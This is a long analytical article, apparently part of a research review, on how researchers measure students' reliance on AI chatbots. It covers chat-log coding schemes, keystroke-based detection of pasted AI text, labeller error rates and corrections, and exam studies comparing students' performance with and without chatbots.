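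The data covered 427 segments from 79 students. In 44% of the segments, students were passive both in how they asked and in how they used the reply. In about a quarter of those, they pasted the task instructions into the chat and the reply into their code. In another 46% of segments, students were more active in one respect than in the other. Students who asked more actively tended to use the reply more actively, but the association was only 0.09 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The way a student words a request is therefore a poor guide to what they do with the reply.

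The researchers' project page describes a case that a chat log alone would misrepresent. A student asked for an example of how to set up the app's data, which counts as constructive because the student chose the form of help. The chatbot replied with the code that the step required, and the student copied it verbatim. Another student repeatedly pasted in the task instructions, the most passive way of asking, but used the replies to write the code independently. A marker who saw only the chats would probably think better of the first student.

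The students had also taken a short test beforehand, with one multiple-choice question for each piece of knowledge. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between students' patterns on central knowledge they already had and on central knowledge they lacked. Almost half the segments on central topics concerned things the student already knew. So a student who copies a step may well have been able to do it alone, although one multiple-choice question is a rough measure of that.

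### Did the patterns predict learning?

After the activity, the students took the same ten-question test again. The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the second score from the first score, the number of segments and how often each of the nine patterns occurred. Two patterns had statistically significant coefficients:

- asking passively but using the reply constructively: +0.37 points per segment
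- asking actively but using the reply passively: −0.62 points per segment

These figures suggest that what students do with a reply matters more than how well they ask for it. But according to the theory, segments that were passive on both axes should have had the worst results, and their coefficient was practically zero (−0.02).

The regression is weak evidence for several reasons. It covers 69 students, because ten never used the chatbot. The average score on the second test was 9 out of 10, which left little room for any pattern to make a difference. With nine patterns tested, there is also roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant even if none mattered. Jin and colleagues say they don't have strong statistical evidence linking the patterns to learning.

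Another problem with the formula is that it includes both the counts of the nine patterns and the number of segments, which is their sum, so the data cannot determine a separate coefficient for each. The published coefficient for the number of segments, 0.023, is exactly the sum of the other nine, which suggests that the software returned one of many equally good solutions. The comparison between the two patterns still holds, because in all of these solutions one more segment of the first kind goes with about one point more than one more segment of the second. The significance of each individual coefficient depends on which solution the software returned.

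### Two rules for mixed cases

Students often do several things within one segment. A student may paste in a block of code and then ask what one line of it does. Jin and colleagues tell coders to record the less reliant level in such cases because they assume it is rarer, so this student's use of the reply counts as active. Under the Johns Hopkins rule, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues count a student as having followed the chatbot if even one component was taken from it.

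The same student can therefore be classified as engaged under one rule and reliant under the other. The Johns Hopkins student who answered 100/293 asked for a specific formula, which is active help-seeking, and probably did the rest alone. In RelianceScope, that use of the reply would count as at least active, but the follow label shows only that the student followed the chatbot.

If the chatbot agrees with the invented student who writes "I get 100/293, is that right?", RelianceScope would give her segment the same pair of levels as that of the student who asked for an example and copied it. Yet she did all of the work and the other student did almost none. Checking her own idea counts as constructive help-seeking. Because the chatbot agreed, she has nothing to change, and reading a reply and moving on counts as passive use. The levels describe how much effort a student visibly put into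 the exchange, not whose reasoning is in the answer.

Chat length also affects the two rules' results in opposite ways. Suppose a student works actively on one reply in five and copies the rest. A segment with one reply has a 20% chance of counting as active, while a segment with five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), although her habits are the same. Now suppose another student uses one reply in five and ignores the rest. By the same arithmetic, the Johns Hopkins rule would label 20% of his one-reply chats and 67% of his five-reply chats as followed. Long chats thus tend to make students look independent under the first rule and dependent under the second.

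The 44% from the programming course is not comparable with the 52% of Johns Hopkins conversations labelled as followed. The 44% leaves out every segment with any visible sign of effort, so the share in which students mostly copied is probably higher. The 52% includes every conversation in which even one formula seems to have helped. The RelianceScope rule is better for finding students who did nothing but copy, because a segment has to be passive throughout to get the lowest levels. The Johns Hopkins rule suits a teacher who wants to know whether the chatbot contributed at all. Jin and colleagues also code the individual messages before combining them, and a marker who kept those codes would not need to choose between the rules.

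### Pasting and retyping

An edit log also records whether text was typed letter by letter or inserted all at once. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course that had started to permit AI, counts any edit that inserts more than two characters as a paste, including AI suggestions accepted inside the editor. The limit is two because the editor automatically adds a closing bracket when a student types an opening one. The researchers compared the number and size of pastes with those from an earlier semester to see whether students were using more AI.

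The broad definition works for comparing semesters, because students rearrange their own code in every semester. But for an individual student, the count would mix the chatbot's code with lines she wrote herself and moved.

A student can avoid pasting by retyping the chatbot's text, but the rhythm of the typing may reveal it. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, build on an experiment by Crossley and colleagues (2024). Paid online workers had written argumentative essays, and other workers copied out 500 of the better ones word for word. Using only the keystrokes, a computer model distinguished the original writing from the copying with 99% accuracy. The writers paused for longer, deleted more and often went back to insert something, while the copyists typed steadily. However, a student who retypes a chatbot's essay may have reason to disguise the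 copying, which these workers did not.

### Separating delegation from collaboration

Crossley's experiment concerned whole essays that somebody else had written. Davalos and Zhang wanted to know whether timing could also identify AI help in programming, and whether it could distinguish delegation from ordinary use. They used three existing sets of records:

- 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid writers composed stories and essays with short suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with each insertion tagged as the writer's or the model's
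- records from 243 programmers who worked on short tasks with AI suggestions and a chatbot, with a copy of their code every 15 to 45 seconds
- 5.1 million keystrokes from 487 students in a 2019 programming course, before students had such tools

None of these includes people pasting in a whole piece of AI work, and the researchers knew of no public data that do, so they simulated it. Each of the 400 artificial writing sessions begins with one to three pasted blocks that make up 90% to 98% of the document. After a reading pause, light editing changes 3% to 12% of the characters at a pace taken from real writers. The 150 artificial programming sessions follow a similar plan.

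The researchers then trained a computer model to sort sessions into three kinds, using only features such as the size of the largest burst of text, the pauses and the share of text deleted. The table gives the model's F1 score for each kind. F1 combines the share of sessions of that kind that the model identified with the share of its labels for that kind that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

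| Kind of session | Writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Collaborative use of AI | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Simulated delegation | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The model misclassified only one of the 1,447 real writing sessions and one of the 219 real programming sessions as delegation. It was much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of real work. Its score of 0.94 for writing is only slightly above the roughly 0.93 that a model would have scored on that row by labelling every real session collaborative, because most of them were. In programming, labelling every real session collaborative would have scored 0.75, more than the model did, although it would have scored zero on the row above.

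The researchers acknowledge that their near-perfect result for delegation owes much to how they defined delegation. The largest burst was 1,477 characters in a typical simulated essay and 167 in a typical collaborative session. A rule that flagged any burst above 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated essays, but also flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. When the simulated students pasted in smaller chunks, the model still caught 82.5%. If the model used only timing, it would completely miss text retyped at a natural pace.

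An answer such as 100/293 is even harder to catch this way. It has seven characters, and the median burst in the 2019 course was six, so its size doesn't show where it came from.

### What people keep

Davalos and Zhang also used the tags in the writing data to track the AI's text after it was inserted. By the final document, the writers had deleted about 7% of the characters that the AI inserted and 10% of their own. Only 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted survived intact, and 62% disappeared altogether.

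One possible reason is that programmers run their code and quickly find out when a suggestion fails, whereas nothing forces an essay writer to reread a sentence. If that is right, copied reasoning is more likely to stay unexamined in an essay than in a program. But the first figure counts characters and the second counts whole suggestions. If a programmer accepts a 40-character suggestion and changes one character, 97.5% of the characters survive but the suggestion is no longer intact. The writers were also choosing among short suggestions, and may have kept most of the ones they accepted because they had accepted only those they liked.

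Some definitions would count a writer who keeps 93% of the AI's prose as over-reliant. Such a writer looks like any other collaborator in the timing data, because the text arrives in small pieces separated by pauses. Writers typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, about nineteen times the usual gap between their keystrokes. They may have been judging the suggestion, or just reading it to see how to go on.

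Typing records can mislead, because dictating an essay or pasting in one's own draft from another program produces the same sudden jump in text as pasting from a chatbot. Davalos and Zhang would use a flag as a reason to talk with the student, but never to settle an accusation. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) describes a course that did not allow AI on programming assignments and required students to install software that recorded their keystrokes. The instructors did not use the records to look for violations that semester, because nobody had yet evaluated how accurately the software detected cheating.

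### Asking the students

Students know things about their work that no log contains, and a questionnaire is the cheapest way to ask. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, developed one for tasks that have no single right answer. They gave it to first- and second-year students in a digital literacy course at an Asian university after two group activities, building a 3D maze and drafting a policy. From 800 responses about the maze, they identified four kinds of use:

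- reflective: revising prompts, reading replies critically, using the chatbot to improve one's own draft
- cautious: looking for errors and sometimes discarding the output
- thoughtless: pasting in the task description, or pasting the output into the solution with no major changes
- collaborative: discussing the output with group mates

Another 730 responses about the maze and 1,173 about the policy fitted the same four groups adequately. The questionnaire's internal consistency was 0.84 out of 1, so students who agreed with one item tended to agree with related ones. This doesn't show that they answered honestly, because a student who gives a flattering answer to one question will probably do the same on the next.

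Hou and colleagues checked high-scoring groups' questionnaire answers against their chat histories. A chat history can confirm that a student pasted in the task description, but it can't confirm that she read the reply critically. The researchers also want to test the questionnaire on students outside the high-performing group.

Reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use were all higher in the maze activity, which involved coding, than in the policy activity. Reflective and thoughtless use can therefore rise together, so a single scale from careless to careful would lose information. A student's answers about one assignment also may not predict their AI use on the next.

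In Jin and colleagues' survey of 91 students, most described limiting their use of the chatbot to some degree, and only two reported having no particular strategy. Yet in the logs from the same activity, the most common pattern among segments was passive on both axes. The students may still have been reporting accurately, because someone can limit how often they ask the chatbot and still copy its answers.

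The survey also revealed reasons for passive behaviour that were not visible in the chat logs, where a student who received a full solution against her wishes looks much like one who sought it. Seventeen students had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it. Some asked broad questions because they could not isolate what they didn't understand, and the chatbot then gave away more than they wanted. One reported "wording challenges" in trying to stop it from revealing the answer. Eighteen found its replies hard to interpret, often because it gave code with little explanation.

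Researchers can get closer to students' reasoning by having them think aloud as they work. If a student says "that has to be in kelvin" before the chatbot mentions it, that is evidence an edit log would miss. Jin and colleagues avoided the method because it disrupts the work they wanted to observe, and it is hardly practical with a room full of students taking a quiz. Interviewing students afterwards is easier. A student who can't explain where the 293 came from probably didn't work it out, but a good explanation, like a good exam result, may come from later study.

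### What stays invisible

These logs cover only the tools that researchers connected to them. Jin and colleagues dropped 11 chat logs because the students had pasted in code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. That was about one log in eight, even though the activity had its own chatbot and the students knew that the researchers were recording them. The true number may be higher, since a student who retyped code from another window would have left no paste to notice. Removing these students probably made the class look less reliant than it was.

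The same gap affects chatbots that run for a whole course. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) counted 555 messages to a course chatbot and notes that its logs can't show students' overall use of AI, because they leave out use of tools such as ChatGPT. An empty chat log is therefore weak evidence of independent work. The ten students in the programming course who never opened the chatbot may have needed no help or found it elsewhere.

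The logs also leave out work done on paper. Suppose two students get the entropy formula from the chatbot, type nothing for two minutes, and then enter 100/293. One used the time to work out the conversion on paper, while the other messaged a friend for the answer. Their edit logs and timings are the same. In the Johns Hopkins quizzes, the time students took to answer after the chatbot's last message varied widely, and nothing in the record accounts for the difference.

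Students may also understand an explanation without leaving any evidence of it. RelianceScope codes a student who reads an explanation, grasps it at once and moves on as passive, and one who has to ask what each symbol means as active. Coders may look for signs of engagement in neighbouring segments, so a follow-up question can raise the level of an earlier exchange, but a student who understood straight away has no reason to ask one.

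## How far can the labels be trusted for a class and for one student?

Since the logs miss so much of what students think, some of the labels that coders base on them will be wrong. Researchers usually check labels by giving the same chats to two coders, either two people or a person and a language model, and counting how often the labels match. The Johns Hopkins and RelianceScope studies report these figures:

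| Label | Coders compared | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: chatbot correct, chatbot relevant, student followed | GPT-4o and experts, on 25 to 27 conversations | over 85% |
| Jin and colleagues: how the student asked for help | three researchers | 83.6% |
| Jin and colleagues: how the student used the reply | three researchers | 71.6% |
| Jin and colleagues: how the student asked for help | best language model and the researchers, on 150 segments | 72.0% |
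| Jin and colleagues: how the student used the reply | best language model and the researchers, on 150 segments | 63.3% |

The three researchers' figures come from their fourth round of coding, after they had settled their disagreements from earlier rounds. They still disagreed on more than a quarter of the segments about what the student had done with a reply, which is the judgement closest to adoption.

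### What an F1 score leaves out

Jin and colleagues tested six language models, and emphasise how well the best ones found passive behaviour. The F1 scores were 0.807 for asking and 0.760 for using replies. The formula is

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose 90 of the 150 segments are really passive, and a model finds 72 of them but also calls 18 others passive. Its F1 is 0.80. A model that called every segment passive would have no misses and 60 false alarms, and would still score 0.75. Qwen3, a small model, scored 0.751 on passive requests for help but chose the right level for only 54% of segments.

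The researchers describe their best F1 scores as comparable to human agreement, but these F1 scores cover only one level, while human agreement covers all three. The fairer comparison is the share of segments for which a model chose the right level, which was 12 points below the human figure for asking and 8 points below for using replies. Even those results are slightly inflated, because they are the best of many combinations of model and prompt on the same 150 segments.

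### Agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by labelling at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Zheng and colleagues report a single agreement figure of 85% for three labels and no kappa, but their published shares allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o labelled 52% of students as having followed the chatbot. Two coders who each said "followed" at random 52% of the time would agree on 50% of cases, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. GPT-4o judged the chatbot correct in 82% of conversations, so random coders would agree on 71% of them, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.49 for that label. A labeller that called every chatbot correct without reading anything would be right about 82% of the time.

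Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, a language model and a researcher agreed on more than 90% of codes on average, yet kappa was sometimes zero or undefined because one code applied to almost everything. Researchers should report percent agreement, kappa, and how common each label was.

### What 25 test cases leave uncertain

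GPT-4o had to match the experts on at least 22 of the 25 conversations to exceed 85% agreement. With 22 matches, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

The test provides even less evidence about each kind of mistake. If 13 of the 25 students had followed the chatbot and 12 had not, only 12 cases would show how GPT-4o treats independent students. Getting 11 of those right would be compatible with a true accuracy between 65% and 99%. The chatbot would have made an error for GPT-4o to find in only four or five of the 25 cases.

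Agreement between coders also tends to fall on new material. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026, *The StudyChat Dataset*) sorted students' messages in a university AI course by purpose, such as asking for code or checking an answer. Two coders who refined the scheme together on 150 messages reached a kappa of 0.91 for the broad categories. When two more people labelled the same messages from the written instructions, the average kappa fell to 0.74, and when all four labelled 154 new messages without discussion, it was 0.58. The language model GPT-4.1 also reached 0.58 against the human coders, so it agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other. The purpose of a message is probably easier to judge than whether a student adopted the reply.

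Some studies, including *AI in the Wild* (2026), a large study of college students' chats, rely on a model's labels without comparing them with human ones.

### The same labeller in two classes

Suppose a labeller correctly classifies 85% of the students who adopted the chatbot's reasoning and 85% of those who didn't. The table shows the results for two classes of 200 students.

| | 100 students adopted | 20 students adopted |
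|---|---|---|
| Adopters labelled "followed" | 85 | 17 |
| Other students labelled "followed" | 15 | 27 |
| Share of the class labelled "followed" | 50% | 22% |
| "Followed" labels that are right | 85% | 39% |
| "Not followed" labels that are right | 85% | 98% |

The labeller is equally accurate in both classes, but the second class has 180 independent students and only 20 adopters. It wrongly labels 15% of the independent students (27) as "followed" and correctly labels 85% of the adopters (17). As a result, 27 of the 44 students labelled "followed" did their own work, and the class appears to have 44 adopters instead of 20.

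A teacher who has only the labels doesn't know how common adoption is in her class. That rate also depends on what counts as adoption. Taking a single formula from the chat may be common in a class where copying whole solutions is rare.

### Correcting the class figure

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect labeller overstates a behaviour when it is rare and understates it when it is common. They correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It uses the labeller's sensitivity (the share of adopters it labels correctly) and its specificity (the share of other students it labels correctly):

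true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second class, this gives (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%, which is the correct rate.

The correction works for the class because subtracting the expected 27 false labels from the total doesn't require knowing which students received them. Each of the 44 labelled students still has a 39% chance of being an adopter.

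The formula also requires GPT-4o's accuracy for followers and for other students separately, but Zheng and colleagues report only overall agreement. If GPT-4o was right about 85% of each group, their estimate that 52% of students were followers hardly changes. If it recognised 95% of followers but only 75% of the others, the corrected share is 38%. If it recognised 75% of followers and 95% of the others, the corrected share is 67%.

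Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for the number of hand-labelled cases. For the Johns Hopkins data, with 25 cases and three mistakes, it is about 46 percentage points wide. If two of the three mistakes were followers whom GPT-4o missed, it runs from 36% to 82%. Narrowing it to 10 points would take at least 400 hand-labelled conversations. The study had only 315, so the experts could have labelled all of them instead.

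The correction can give impossible results when there are very few labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), researchers applied it to a film catalogue for which they had only three examples of one label, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Comparisons between groups are riskier still, because a labeller may make more mistakes in one group, such as students who write long chats. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting both groups with the same error rates can then make the comparison worse. Suppose 30% of students adopt in each of two classes, but the labeller recognises only 70% of independent students in the class with long chats, compared with 85% in the other. The raw labels show adoption by 46.5% of the class with long chats and 36% of the other. Correcting both figures with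 the error rates from the short chats gives 45% and 30%, which widens a difference that does not exist. In one of Fiedler's tests, where language models judged the answers of two other models, the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Researchers who compare classes therefore need hand-labelled cases from each.

### Human coders do not see the thinking either

These calculations treat the human labels as the truth, but the experts can only guess at adoption too. Suppose the experts label students correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-4o agrees with the experts 85% of the time, whether or not they are right. Then GPT-4o is right 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the time. If its accuracy is the same for adopters and non-adopters, only about a quarter of its "followed" labels in the class with 20 adopters would be correct.

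Experts are least reliable on disputed cases, where a teacher would most want their help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that different language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The average agreement rate over all chats therefore overstates how reliable the label is for a disputed chat.

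People and models can each label consistently and still differ from each other, so consistency among coders is not much reassurance. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026) found this when people and models coded how deeply participants engaged in discussions. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), a study of student conversations with chatbots, models gave an average rating of 3.00 where people gave 1.49.

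The chatbot's style may mislead coders too. According to *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), an elaborate reply can make a conversation look thoughtful when the student contributed very little. Coders can also miss thinking that students express indirectly. In the Israeli course, students rejected a reply outright in only four prompts. Kontorovich and Wallach found that they more often expressed doubt by asking for clarification.

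A stricter rule can make the positive labels more trustworthy. *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning* (2026) compared students' chats with their reports in an astronomy laboratory course. It recorded a strong link only when a specific item, such as a decision or a justification, appeared in both, and did not treat general similarity as evidence of AI influence. Suppose such a rule finds only half of the adopters but wrongly labels 1% of the other students. In the class with 20 adopters, it would label about 10 of them and 2 other students, so about 85% of its positive labels would be right. It would miss the other 10 adopters.

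### Checking labels against students' own accounts

Few researchers have asked students about the chats that others code. Lin and colleagues had 16 students go through 50 of their own chats, mark which parts they had copied and which they had used to support their learning, and explain why. But the purpose was to learn about students' habits, not to test a coder's labels.

Another method is to match students' spoken thoughts with the log. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) linked each remark students made while thinking aloud to their most recent action in tutoring software. It studied "gaming the system", or exploiting a program's hints and feedback to get answers without learning. Researchers could do the same with a sample of students whose chats coders also label.

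Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 students with high, middling and low scores on their reliance questionnaire, to see whether the behaviour the students described matched their answers. This compares two kinds of self-report, without chat logs. In the survey, 28 of the 382 students gave suspiciously long runs of identical answers, so students' own accounts contain errors too.

Researchers could test the follow label more directly by having some students write down what they can already do before opening the chat, then having coders label those chats without seeing the notes. The results could be used to estimate the label's sensitivity and specificity. Like asking for a first answer, though, this might change how students use the chatbot, and the rates would then not apply to other students. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that checking more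 cases reduces uncertainty but still relies on the assumption that those cases resemble the rest.

### Research, feedback, grades and accusations

The labels can support estimates for groups of several hundred students if researchers measure both error rates separately for each group they compare. One class is usually too small. With 30 students, half of them labelled "followed", the corrected share is uncertain by about 26 percentage points in either direction, even if the researchers know both error rates exactly.

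In feedback to a student, a wrong label does little harm if the teacher or software phrases it as a question, such as whether she could do the next problem without the formula. She knows what she did and can disagree. Telling her that she relied too much on the chatbot is harder to justify when, as in the second class, six in ten such messages would be wrong.

Small error rates add up when the labels are used to grade a quiz. If a labeller is right 85% of the time, a student who works out all ten answers alone has an 80% chance of receiving at least one "followed" label. If only students with five or more of these labels lost marks, her chance of being wrongly penalised would fall to about 1%, provided the labeller's mistakes were independent. But a student who always works on paper and then asks the chatbot for the formula to check herself may receive the same wrong label ten times.

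If a teacher accused every student labelled as an adopter in the class with 20 adopters, 27 of the 44 accused students would be innocent. For 95% of the accusations to be right, the labeller could wrongly label no more than about 0.5% of independent students as adopters. To be confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to test the labeller on about 600 students known to have worked independently and find no false labels. The Johns Hopkins check included roughly 12 students whom the experts had labelled as independent.

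## How much do students depend on chatbots, and how do they do without them?

Researchers can study dependence by comparing students' marks, without labelling their chats. When an exam allows chatbots, they can compare students who used one with students who did not. When an exam doesn't allow them, they can see how well students who practised with a chatbot do without one.

### Exams that allowed chatbots

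InternetUA's *ШІ може погіршити ваші результати на іспиті* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that relays an Earth.com article, describes an exam in an introductory course on qualitative research methods at the University of Eastern Finland. The course is compulsory for students of social sciences, business and some other subjects. Students could use AI in the exam if they disclosed it, and 159 of the 891 students (18%) did so, mostly with ChatGPT.

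After the teacher had marked the exam, the researchers compared the students' answers with what they had written about their AI use. Most commonly, students took the chatbot's answer and edited it lightly. Others asked for ideas and wrote the answer themselves. The rarest approach was to write an answer first and then ask the chatbot what was missing. The average scores on two of the three tasks were:

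| Task | Edited the chatbot's answer | Disclosed no AI use | Asked for feedback on their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a key concept (3 points) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Analyse a small data set (6 points) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The order was the same on the third task, assessing a research design. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the marking scheme, which rewarded the use of course materials. The chatbot's definitions read smoothly but were generic.

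These figures show only an association, because students chose how to use the chatbot. A student who can write a nearly complete answer before asking for feedback would probably have scored well without the feedback. Some students in the middle column may also have used a chatbot without reporting it.

InternetUA adds that AI users scored higher overall than non-users, but it gives no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the table. If half of the users edited the chatbot's answer, 30% asked for ideas and 20% asked for feedback, those who asked for ideas would have had to average more than 5.3 points out of 6 on the data task for users to outscore non-users. That is almost as high as the average of those who asked for feedback. Such a high average is possible, but "overall" seems more likely to refer to something else, such as the course grade. Among users, 65% spent less than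 three hours on the exam, compared with 48% of non-users.

An older study, *When Chatting Isn't Cheating* by Joyner, Beda and colleagues, examined exams from 2023 in two online master's courses in computer science at Georgia Tech. Students could consult anything on the internet except other people, and the exam software recorded the sites they opened, so the study did not have to rely on disclosure. Between 6% and 34% of students opened an AI site, depending on the exam, and they scored about the same as everyone else.

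In one of the courses, 92 students used AI on one exam and not on the other. They averaged 82.6% with it and 81.6% without. Comparing each student's two scores controls for lasting differences in ability, but students may have used AI on the exam they felt less ready for.

Joyner and colleagues also watched screen recordings of 20 sessions in which the software had logged an AI site. In six, the student never used the AI. Three had gone to the site only to read a paper, and three had left ChatGPT open in the background. Eight students used ChatGPT for the whole exam. The exam software blocked copying, so several used image-to-text tools to get the questions into the chat. Five of the eight mostly accepted its answers and scored, on average, 4% below their class. The other three checked its answers against the textbook, lecture videos or Google and scored about 2% above. With so few students,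 those differences could easily be due to chance.

Chatbots have improved so much since 2023 that the equal scores found then are weak evidence about exams now. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* cites an experiment by Xiao and colleagues (2025) in which access to AI raised scores in graduate bioprocess engineering exams by an average of 36%. With gains that large, a good mark on an exam that allows AI may reflect the chatbot's ability more than the student's.

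### How many students use the chatbots they are given

Many students use a chatbot little or not at all, even when access is easy. Hellas, Leinonen and Leppänen (2024), in *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom*, put a free GPT-4 chatbot into the online materials of three courses at Aalto University in Finland in autumn 2023. Nearly everyone used it in a course about language models, but only 22% and 24% of students used it in the other two. Across the three courses, 18 of the 214 students in the analysis sent more than half of all messages. Use was also light in the Johns Hopkins quizzes that autumn, when nearly half of the chatbot's users stopped after one question.

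The Aalto log covers only the course's own chatbot. Students with more experience of language models sent it fewer messages, and some may have preferred a chatbot they already used. Hellas and colleagues suggest instead that novices sent more because they were trying out the course chatbot.

More recent figures are higher. In the Carnegie Mellon proof course, 106 of 152 students used the chatbot between the second and third midterm exams. A class average doesn't show whether a few students depend heavily on the chatbot while many hardly use it.

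### Practising with a chatbot and then taking a test alone

The best-known experiment on how students perform without a chatbot took place in a Turkish high school. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. If students without a chatbot averaged 60 points on the test, those who had practised with one would have averaged about 50.

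A third group had a version of ChatGPT that gave hints without revealing the answer. These students did by far the best in practice, solving 127% more problems than the students with no chatbot, who did the worst. But they did no better than that group on the test.

In their 2025 experiment, Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random, so the 17% loss is an effect of the chatbot and not of weaker students choosing to use it. But the sessions were short. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that students practised and took the test within the same 90 minutes, and that Bastani's team had loaded the problems into the chatbot beforehand, which made it very easy to ask for answers.

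Chen and colleagues' proof course at Carnegie Mellon lasted much longer. A randomly assigned group of students got earlier access to a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool, and their homework scores rose but their exam scores did not. The estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 0.7, which practically rules out a gain of more than a point but not a loss of five.

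The experiment tested the effect of access, and 16 of the 75 students with early access never used either tool. The course also allowed other resources for homework, so some students in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT. Both facts mean the groups were more alike, which would make any effect, good or bad, look smaller.

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same results for 148 students. It is an earlier paper on the same course and random assignment, so it is not independent confirmation.

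### Do heavy users do worse because of the chatbot?

After the second midterm, all students in the proof course had unlimited access to the chatbot and the feedback tool. Every additional 100 chatbot messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower (95% CI 0.4 to 5.7) on the third midterm, which students took without AI. This estimate controls for students' second midterm score, initial confidence and use of the feedback tool.

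Students chose how many messages to send, however, so weaker students may have asked more, and there are good signs that they did. Students with lower scores on the second midterm tended to send more messages before the third (a correlation of −0.31). Among students with the same score, those whose confidence was one point higher on a seven-point scale sent 39% fewer messages.

Chen and colleagues traced a path from low confidence through chatbot use to exam scores. A student one point less confident sent about 20.6 more messages, and each message was associated with a score 0.0302 points lower, so the path accounts for 20.6 × 0.0302, or about 0.62 points. Each point less of confidence was also directly associated with a score 4.2 points lower, nearly seven times as much. The 0.62 points are an effect of the chatbot only if the messages themselves lower scores.

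Controlling for the earlier exam score reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because one exam is an imperfect measure of ability. Suppose two students both scored 70 on the second midterm. One usually gets 60 and had a good day, and the other usually gets 80 and had a bad one. The first student will probably score lower on the third midterm, and if she also finds the homework harder, she will send the chatbot more messages. The statistical model treats the two as equally able, so it attributes some of the difference in their third-midterm scores to the chatbot.

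Students who used the feedback tool more did not score significantly lower. That tool comments only on a proof the student has already written, whereas the chatbot answers any question. Chen and colleagues take this result as a reason to prefer tools that require an attempt. This is plausible, but students chose which tool to use, and those with a proof to submit may have been struggling less.

A much smaller study, *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026), followed 68 students through a third-year course on summarising and criticising research papers. Students could use chatbots for the weekly homework if they reported it, and they took three midterms with the same kinds of task unaided. They earned homework marks just for completing the work, which gave them one less reason to have a chatbot do it. Still,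 23 students reported using one at least once.

| Midterm | Average score of students with no reported use so far | Average score of students with some reported use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6% | 71.2% |
| Second | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Third | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. The gap halved at the second midterm, mainly because students who had not used a chatbot did worse.

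Park and colleagues then divided the 23 users into 16 who had used a chatbot for up to a third of their submissions and seven who had used one for at least half. The lighter users scored 7% to 8% higher than the heavier users on all three midterms and came within about 3% of the non-users. The researchers did not test this comparison statistically because the groups were small and unequal.

In a group of seven, one student can change the average a lot. One of the heavy users handed in only three of the 13 assignments, all with a chatbot's help, and may have had problems unrelated to AI. Another, who asked only for summaries of the papers, scored 65%, 48% and 38% on the three midterms. If the other six had averaged 78% on the last midterm, this student alone would have lowered the group's average by almost six points. The decline is consistent with summaries having replaced reading, but the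 student had already scored well below average on the first midterm, before starting to use a chatbot.

Other students don't fit a simple pattern. One heavy user asked for almost every kind of help except a complete answer, and improved from 69% to 79%. Two lighter users, who mostly had the chatbot write their answers, rose from 54% to 78% and from 65% to 76%. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the midterms how much help they could use and still do well, since the exams had the same tasks as the homework. Students would not get this warning in a course whose exams look nothing like its homework.

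Two further studies link AI use to lower scores. In spring 2026, researchers studied 160 students in three first-year programming courses at the Norwegian university NTNU, where students could use AI during the term but not in the exam. Those who did not use AI did best, and those who turned to it automatically whenever they met a problem got clearly lower grades, according to *Studenter som ikke brukte KI, presterte best på eksamen* (2026), an NTNU-produced article on forskning.no. Wecks, Voshaar and colleagues (2024) used detection software on students' essays to identify AI users, who scored 6.71 points out of 100 lower than the others. However, a detector that tends to flag weak writers would produce such a gap even if nobody had used AI.

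### What a request for an answer can mean

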